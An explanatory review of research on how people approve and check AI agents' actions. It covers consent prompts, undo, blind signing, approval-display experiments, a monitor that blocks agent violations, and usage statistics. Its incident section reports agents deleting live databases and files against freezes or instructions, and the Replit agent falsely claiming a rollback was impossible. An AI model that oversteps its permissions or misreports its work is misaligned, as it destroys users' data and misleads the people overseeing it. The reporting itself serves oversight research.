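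A group of 22 is too small to show how common each view is, but the interviews suggest that the word "deleted" can mislead people. Someone who thinks only about what is on the screen may believe that an embarrassing message no longer exists anywhere, while someone who assumes that companies keep copies of everything may count on getting a lost file back. Murillo and colleagues saw promise in explanations that mention where the data is, such as on servers or in "the cloud". For Martin, such an explanation could be "delete the files from the shared drive, for everyone who uses it".

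WhatsApp lets the sender of a recent message choose between "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone", labels that make clear whose copy will be deleted. But "Delete for everyone" suggests a more complete deletion than the app can provide. The recipient may already have read the message or taken a screenshot, and the chat displays a notice that a message was deleted. If an agent reports, "I deleted the message for everyone," the user still needs to know whether anyone could have seen it first.

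### Undo and confirmation

Since people misread prompts and click through them, interface designers have long argued for making actions reversible instead. In *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman advised making actions reversible as far as possible, and making those that are both irreversible and serious difficult to do. He was writing about slips, in which someone intends the right thing but does another, such as deleting the wrong file.

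Norman also explained why the question "Are you sure?" catches so few slips. A person who has just asked to delete a file is sure they want to delete something, so they confirm, even if they chose the wrong file. People often notice that mistake only when they see the result, so undo is more useful than a confirmation that appears beforehand.

The browser studies support this doubt about confirmations. In the copy of Firefox's warning, people had to click twice to continue, and 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. The real Firefox had a third step, a dialog with more technical information, which stopped about 15% of the people who reached it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users make a single decision when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change it.

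Extra clicks do matter in some prompts. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment on cookie banners in which placing options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards whatever was easier to reach. Perhaps most visitors don't care enough about cookies to hunt for a setting, while someone who continues past a security warning badly wants to see the page. Martin has asked for a tidy drive, so he is probably more like the person who continues past the warning, and another "Are you sure?" would do little to stop him.

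Typing a confirmation phrase, as Cloudscape's guidance requires for some deletions, should at least prevent an accidental click from deleting anything. Typing the folder's name would also make Martin look at which folder he is deleting. He could do either without learning that Priya owns 38 of the files.

If the agent moved the folder to a bin instead, Priya could notice that her files were missing and restore them. She knows things about those files that Martin doesn't, and undo is the only one of these safeguards that lets her use that knowledge. Undo would also make many prompts unnecessary, leaving people more attention for the rest. But the bin must keep the files long enough for her to notice, and restoring them mustn't overwrite anyone's later work.

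Messages are harder to undo because the recipient may already have read them. Gmail's "Undo send" holds an email for up to thirty seconds before sending it, so it cancels the email rather than retracting it. That delay helps someone who notices a wrong address right after clicking, but not a user who learns about an agent's email from a work report an hour later. For emails sent by agents, the options are a longer delay or a confirmation prompt that people understand.

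### Payments that nobody can reverse

Cryptocurrency wallets must rely on such prompts. A wallet is a program or device that holds the secret keys to someone's funds and uses them to sign transactions. Once the network has confirmed a signed payment, no bank can reverse it, and the money comes back only if the recipient returns it.

For years, many cryptocurrency wallets asked people to approve data they couldn't read. On Ethereum, a network that runs programs called smart contracts, a common request is a call to a function named `approve`. It lets another party, usually a smart contract, withdraw up to a stated amount of one of the user's currencies, or tokens. In raw form, the request is a string of 136 letters and digits that starts with `095ea7b3`. Signing such data without a readable explanation is called blind signing.

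An approval lets another party withdraw a user's tokens until the user cancels it, and nobody can reverse those withdrawals. It can look harmless because granting it moves no money, and reversible because the user can cancel it later. Apps often ask for the largest amount the field can hold, a 78-digit number, so that they won't have to ask again. That permission covers all the tokens of that kind that the user has now and any they buy later.

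Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, found that 60% of 25.4 million token approvals on Ethereum were unlimited. They also inspected the screens of 22 apps and nine wallets. All 22 apps asked for unlimited approval, only three of the 31 interfaces explained what an approval was, and five let the user change the amount. These figures don't show how many people understood what they had signed.

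A readable summary does not protect users if it comes from a compromised source. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web interface that its staff used to approve transfers. The interface displayed a routine transfer, but the data they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

"Clear signing" is meant to close this gap by generating the description from the transaction itself. Under the Ethereum standard ERC-7730, which began at the wallet maker Ledger, a description file lists the fields of each type of call and how to display them. The wallet fills in this template with the transaction's actual data. For an approval, it could show the app's name, the token and the amount, with "Unlimited" in place of the 78-digit number. The website requesting the signature can't substitute its own friendlier description.

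An agent's approval prompts could use the same method. A template for `delete_folder` could always turn `permanent: true` into "Nobody can restore these files from the bin", without relying on a model to include the warning. But a badly written template would mislead everyone who relied on it, and even a good one can't supply facts that aren't in the call, such as whether an app is trustworthy or who owns the files.

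The standard specifies what a wallet displays, but that doesn't show that people will understand it. Chrome's plain-language text was also accurate, but on its own it changed behaviour by barely one percentage point. A good test of clear signing would show people a prompt for an unlimited approval and ask how much the app could take next month, including tokens they hadn't bought yet.

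## Experiments in which people approve or check agents' actions

Studies of consent forms and computer warnings give only indirect evidence of how people respond to an agent's approval prompts and work reports. Researchers have recently begun to test this directly by showing people an agent's requests or results, some of them bad, and counting how many of the bad ones they accept.

### Four versions of an approval prompt

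The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to Martin's situation. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each decided whether to allow twelve requests from an agent that handled email, calendars, documents and purchases, making 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests would have broken a rule the user had set at the start.

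In one of their examples, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the detailed records the user wanted to withhold. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. The researchers call this one a cumulative violation, because a reader can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Priya's ownership of 38 files is hidden in much the same way.

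Twenty people saw each of four displays. The simplest was a short description of the action, and another added the exact arguments of the tool call. A fuller version also quoted the user's rule and listed everything the agent had done so far, in chronological order.

The researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as that full log but arranged them around the decision. A statement just above the buttons described what the request would do, given the earlier steps. In the auditor example, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from the detailed records and would now send it to the auditor. Readers could open the log entries that supported the statement, and they decided for themselves whether the request broke the rule.

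| What people saw | Unsafe requests allowed | Harmless requests allowed | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's rule and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

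The gap between approval rates for safe and unsafe requests, which shows how well people told them apart, grew from 36.7 percentage points with the short description to 61.7 with the ledger. People became slightly more suspicious of safe requests, but this explains only a small part of the drop in approvals of unsafe ones.

Most of that drop came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the short description to the full log, and by another 8.3 from the full log to the ledger, which rearranged the same facts. The full log added both the user's rule and the agent's history, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered more.

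It is uncertain whether the rearrangement helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference or been slightly worse. The interval is wide because only 20 people used each display, and twelve decisions by one person provide less information than twelve by different people. An interval of similar width around the 22.5-point drop would be well away from zero, so the evidence for including the missing facts is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of arranging them.

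The ledger also did not help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, people allowed 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through three or four files.

People made better decisions with the ledger but took longer. At the median times, forty prompts would take about 22 minutes with the ledger and 11 with the short description. People also rated the ledger as more demanding, at 43.0 on a 100-point workload scale compared with 27.3 for the short description.

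The small drop in approvals of harmless requests would matter more in ordinary use, where very few requests are unsafe. If ten of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people responded as they did in the experiment, they would allow two or three of those ten with the ledger and five or six with the short description. But with the ledger they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests, compared with about 80 with the short description. That is roughly 19 extra refusals for each additional unsafe action stopped, which might be worthwhile for permanent deletions but not for moving files to a bin.

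Adding the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals by 11.7 points, but these requests had readable arguments, such as a file name and a recipient. Real commands are often harder to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming files, counts 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. Even a short command can be hard to interpret if it runs a script, because the prompt may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

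### Where the stated consequence comes from

In the experiment with volunteers, the statements about consequences were correct. A real product would need software to determine those consequences, so Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor behind the ledger. It records the calls the agent makes, does not rely on the agent's own account of them, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. Before an important action, it compares the likely effect with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

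The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, which are also the hardest for people to detect.

The researchers then let the monitor block actions by itself. One agent had carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs designed to provoke them, and the monitor cut this to 6. For another agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

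A version of the monitor that didn't check the user's rule found only 37.5% of the cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. This result is relevant to anyone who writes generic warnings. A warning such as "This action sends data outside the company" may be true of dozens of legitimate emails a day. "This file contains the records you asked me not to send" is useful because it refers to what this user wanted.

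The monitor also depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case meant that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed. The monitor tracks where data came from, and nobody has tested a version that tracks whether an action can be undone. Such a version would have the same difficulty on a drive whose backup settings it couldn't read.

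This study also did not test what happens when the stated consequence is wrong. People who learn to rely on the sentence above the buttons might stop opening the log. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately false or incomplete statements to see whether people catch them.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, half of which called for a refusal. Most people who use an agent are busy with something else and have seen many harmless prompts in a row. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, describes an experiment closer to those conditions.

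A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it caused no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it.

Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop looks like the habituation researchers have observed with computer warnings. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

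Anthropic's announcement doesn't reproduce the text that testers read, which is the most important detail for anyone interested in lay summaries. It describes the text as a command, without indicating whether a plain-language explanation accompanied it. The experiment also didn't compare different wordings, so it measures whether people pay attention to prompts more than whether a good description helps those who do. A tester who clicks "allow" without reading will miss a plain warning such as "Nobody will be able to restore these files" as easily as a line of code.

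The test setting also makes the 13.6% hard to interpret. The testers weren't working on their own code, so some may have understood the command and decided nothing of value was at risk. They might have refused more often on a project they cared about. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product, where an automatic check, rather than the user, now reviews most actions. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had allowed, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment.

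Volunteers given only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the testers' rate. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but likely reasons are that the testers had a separate job to do and saw only one bad prompt. Martin's circumstances are closer to the testers', so the percentages in the volunteers' table are probably too optimistic for him.

A warning that interrupts people can recover some of this lost attention. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, with agents that the researchers had secretly set up to mislead them. People spotted a problem 8.6% of the time with a static notice about risks, 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on the screen, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work.

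The alert helped most when people could easily check what it was about. In a task with cover letters, the rate rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert. In the travel task, where people had to go through a whole itinerary to check it, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An interruption is more useful if it gives the reader something specific to verify. Martin would have to search the folder to check "This may affect other people", but he could check "Priya owns 38 of these files" by messaging her.

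### Clearer displays and false confidence

People also have to check an agent's work after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, a program that lets users watch and steer an agent as it browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

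The researchers first observed people using the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Together, the people and the agent made errors in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

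Next, the researchers tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39.1% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52.2% with the linked paragraph and 65.2% with the specification. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain part of the difference.

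People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Work reports can mislead people in the same way, because they tend to list sensible steps. "I found the old drafts, checked when each was last opened and removed the folder" sounds careful enough that Martin may not ask whose drafts they were. The participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification highest because it included what the agent had failed to find. An agent could include a similar list in its report, with entries such as "I assumed that you own everything in this folder."

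For the final study, the researchers built these ideas into a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one.

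Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. They missed the same number of errors with each display, 11 out of 24, as calculated from the published averages.

With the new display, average confidence among people who missed an error rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, higher than when people caught one (4.23). The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

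Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements were a problem. The researchers had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete also got a check mark. The clearer layout made the agent's mistake easier to read but gave people no more reason to doubt it.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, by contrast, made people's confidence better match whether they were right. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The score was 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the full log and 0.143 with the ledger. The ledger took its facts from an independent record and gave no verdict, which may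 be why it didn't mislead people in the same way. But the tasks were also very different, since people in the Magentic-UI study checked answers to factual questions and could look things up, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged actions that hadn't happened yet.

Warnings can also give false reassurance. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts. Some took an alert as a sign that the system was looking after them. A prompt that ends "Checked for side effects ✓" might have the same effect. It would be safer for the agent to state what it checked and what it couldn't, for example "I checked who owns the files, but not whether anyone links to them."

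### When to ask

Asking people to check at the right moment can save work even if the wording stays the same. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. After learning that a result was wrong, people commonly read through the agent's history from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers used this pattern to calculate how often an agent should pause for a check to minimize the total time spent on checks and expected repairs.

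Forty-eight people then supervised agents with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. But the calculation assumes that the agent can redo the work after a mistake. If step four of ten permanently deletes a folder, a check after step five can't bring it back. Irreversible actions therefore need their own check immediately before they happen.

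People can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, but nobody had asked for the other seven, which included reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

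All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that nobody had requested. A third group first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

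People who decided on every action allowed 40.3% of unrequested actions, and those who had the model's help allowed 46.1%. People who set their own rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who decided on everything. They had chosen "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. When asked, they allowed 66.8% of the unrequested actions.

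Yan can't explain why these people were so permissive. Perhaps they felt that the serious checking was over once they had set a rule. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did, so people's impressions of their own oversight were again a poor guide to how well it worked.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time over the simulated day once the time spent setting them was included. How well an "ask me first" rule protects people depends on the prompt they then see.

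### Nobody has varied only the warning

None of these experiments isolated the effect of stating that an action is permanent. One of Yan's descriptions read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed it. The same number allowed the assistant to buy $12 of travel insurance, so the word "permanently" doesn't seem to have made people especially wary. But the study didn't test a version without the word, so it can't show whether more people would have allowed the deletion if the word had been left out. The study's other two deletions aren't a useful comparison, because they involved a promotional email and a duplicate document, and the user had asked for both. Yan lists experiments on the wording of actions as future work.

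People seem to care about permanence when they notice it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent emailed a professor without showing them the message first, average trust was 3.10, the lowest for any task, and the wish to approve such actions beforehand was 4.65, the highest. The task with the highest stakes was checking which file to submit for a grade, but the agent only gave advice, and the ratings were 3.80 for trust and 2.40 for wanting approval.

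This could equally be a reaction to permanence, because nobody can unsend the email, or to the professor reading it. Pochampally and colleagues say their study can't separate the two, and they call for another that varies each independently.

The students also objected to side effects that the agent left out of its report. In the scheduling task, eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned doing so. The file did no harm, so the complaint was only about the omission. But every student used the same agent, and the study had no comparison group whose agent mentioned the file.

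The benchmark *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) comes closer to changing permanence alone, although it wasn't designed to test descriptions on users. It uses pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the bin or deletes it permanently. Ten AI models made the decisions, and three computer science students supplied human judgements for comparison. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way, such as whether the task could succeed.

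Even perfect pairs of that kind change the action, whereas a test of lay summaries has to keep the action the same and change only what the description mentions. Martin's deletion would suit such a test well. Some people would read "Delete the folder Old drafts", and others would also read "Nobody will be able to restore the files." Other groups would see the number of files or Priya's name added separately, so researchers could tell which fact changed people's decisions.

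The same participants would also need to judge harmless actions, because a summary is useless if it makes everyone refuse everything. They would need another task to work on during the experiment, and most of the approval prompts would need to be routine. Afterwards, the researchers should ask each participant what they expected to find in the bin, because someone may refuse a permanent deletion because it looks like the wrong folder, without realising that it is permanent.

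Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the sentence about restoring files reduces approvals from 40% to 30%. With one decision from each person, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed for each wording is about:

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 7.84 comes from the significance threshold and the chance of detection, and the 0.1 is the difference in approvals. Each wording would need more than three times as many people as Yan's whole study, but that is feasible. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who all saw the same kind of prompt, would have been nearly enough to compare three wordings.

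## Evidence from agents in everyday use

Statistics from companies that run agents and accounts by people who lost data reflect everyday use more closely than experiments do. An experiment can control what a prompt says, but it can't easily recreate ordinary work, when users are handling their own files and want to finish something. Anthropic has published unusually detailed statistics, mostly about its coding agent, Claude Code.

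### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. It published both figures in August 2026, when it announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

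The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether people read the prompts. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, someone who read every word would approve 99%, and someone who read nothing would approve 100%. The share of dangerous prompts that people refuse would be more useful. Anthropic reports that share for its paid testers (13.6%), but not for people working on their own projects.

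Most of the prompts are harmless, which probably explains much of the 97% approval rate, though perhaps less than it would have a year earlier. Many users have told Claude Code to stop asking about routine commands, so the prompts they still see should be riskier than average, yet people approve nearly all of them.

The gap between prompts and plans has other possible causes. A plan covers the whole task and arrives while the user is still thinking about what they want, whereas a command may be one of two hundred small steps, in a notation the user can't read. Most tasks also have several acceptable solutions, so a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another, and the only consequence is a revision. The 39% is good evidence that people push back when they have an opinion about what they are reading, but not that they notice danger.

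Martin might well object to the plan "I'll delete any drafts older than a year", because he knows which old drafts he still uses. But an agent often writes its plan before looking inside the folder, so the plan may also omit Priya's 38 files.

### Users who switch the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing any Python program is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can also delete a folder.

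62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These users often don't see a prompt, so its wording makes no difference.

People who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

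That works well for a mistake in a draft, but a deletion may finish before the user can interrupt it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 to see whether manual approval prevented more harm than its automatic check. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with overwriting a scratch file scoring 0, deleting rows from a company's live database 7, and leaking its entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

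Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least severity 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These aren't rates of harm in ordinary use, because nearly all harmless sessions are presumably missing from the sample. In ordinary use, serious harm could even be more common in automatically checked sessions than in manual ones. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the automatically checked ones, the flagged sessions would include 63 manual ones with serious harm (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 automatically checked ones (2.4% of 3,000). The order reverses once automatically checked sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't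 report how often its systems flagged either kind, so outsiders can't rule this out, although there is no particular reason to expect such a large difference.

Users also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The automatic check was still optional, and the people who chose it may have worked on different projects. Even under "manual approval", a user's own rule might have let the harmful command through without anyone seeing it. Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with the model's grading of what a user had explicitly requested, which is hard to judge when the request was to "clean up".

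The result is consistent with that of the experiment with testers, and together they make it hard to believe that a prompt reliably stops serious harm. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the automatic check is.

### How many actions are irreversible

For the study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents. Claude judged each call in context and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also judged that 80% of calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

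The 0.8% is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi's registry classifies as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because agents use most of their calls to read and make small edits, so they may seldom call irreversible tools even though the registry lists many.

Users may still encounter irreversible actions fairly often. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks would have none and some would have dozens. Sampling by call also gives long programming jobs more weight than short tasks, such as looking up an address and sending one email, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

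Claude also had to judge whether an action was permanent from the conversation around a single call, without inspecting the drive or the backups. Some of the calls may have been simulations, since Anthropic couldn't tell tests from real work. The 0.8% is a rough sign that irreversible actions are rare enough to justify a separate confirmation prompt. At that rate, an agent that asked only about them would ask about eight times in a thousand calls.

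### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

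The agent deleted the database without asking Lemkin for approval, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, the agent had also assumed its change would be safe.

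These explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin's question already accused the agent of wiping the database during the freeze without asking. A model can produce a plausible confession to such a question whatever the cause was.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin soon posted a correction, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that the operation could not be reversed.

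Accounts differ on whether the agent lied. SaaStr accuses it of trying to conceal what it had done. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" but, according to TechTarget, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, the agent had no basis for any claim about backups, and it should have reported, "I deleted the database, and I don't know whether Replit can restore it."

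The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is less sympathetic to Lemkin. Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes, and outsiders can't reconstruct the sequence of events because Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts. Lemkin accepted some of this criticism, telling Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

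This warning wrongly described the loss as permanent, and a user who believed it could have given up on data that was recoverable in a few clicks. People usually worry that warnings about permanence may be missing, rather than incorrect.

Replit's current instructions for restoring a backup show a better way to describe permanence. Replit's *Data recovery* says that a restore doesn't delete the current data, "but getting it back requires help from Replit support", so users learn both that they can undo the restore and that they can't do it alone.

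### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The main account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, as reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

Again, nobody had requested the deletion or had a chance to refuse it. The agent's instructions reportedly prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, the agent wrote that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and "should have asked you first". It could also produce the right warning, describing the deletion of a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but it did so only in this later reply.

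The warning was also too strong. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company had its data back two days later. Mallett doesn't say who restored it or how, and includes no reply from Cursor or Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether PocketOS could have recovered the data on its own.

Recovering the data didn't undo the harm from the outage. PocketOS was down for 30 hours over a weekend, and its customers lost access to their bookings. Recovering Saturday's reservations on Monday is little help to a rental company that needed them on Saturday. "Recoverable within two days" would have been more accurate than "irreversible", and it would still have been a good reason to refuse.

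### 48,218 files behind 614 links

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

The developer had asked the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had also asked it to leave the original files alone, and ten similar jobs had gone well. An existing script couldn't update the mirror, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted what it found there.

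The log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of which were from the old mirror. The agent seems to have misjudged the scope of the deletion, though nothing in its instructions or intentions showed the error. If it had asked for approval first, it would probably have written "Delete the old mirror and build a new one", and the developer would have had good reason to agree. The accounts don't record whether a prompt appeared.

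The agent told him to stop and read because it had broken something. This report was better than the one Lemkin got, since it was prompt and put the bad news first, but it came after the script had finished.

The script also deleted Git's saved copies, which were in a folder inside the project, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the file history unrecoverable, but people on Reddit suggested recovery programs, and none of the reports says whether he tried them.

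All of this depends on one person's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and the original post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* therefore says only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. The coverage includes no reply from Anthropic.

The developer Alexey Grigorev suffered a similar loss. In *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Ferreira blames it partly on the wide permissions Grigorev had granted. In this case too, the agent deleted the backups along with the data. When an agent describes how permanent an action is, it shouldn't count a backup that it can reach with the same command.

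### "Yeah go ahead"

In the case most like Martin's, the user did get to decide. In Mergify's *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, a developer describes answering "yeah go ahead" to an agent's offer to "clean up all worktrees", without thinking about what the offer covered. A worktree is an extra working folder for a project, and people use several to keep unfinished pieces of work apart.

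Git normally refuses to remove a worktree (a working folder) containing changes that haven't been saved to the project's history. The agent had to override this check with `--force` for the first worktree because its folder was already gone. It then used `--force` for all the rest, deleting half-finished features that had no saved copy.

The agent reassured the developer, "The branches still exist. Only the working directories were deleted." This was accurate but badly incomplete, because the branches held only the last saved versions and the developer's current work was in the deleted directories.

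A better prompt could plausibly have prevented the loss here. It could have been as short as "Delete 29 working folders, including unsaved changes that nobody can recover", and the agent could have used Git to find out which folders had such changes. Anthropic has since added this kind of information to its automatic check, which now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

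### Losses that better wording could have prevented

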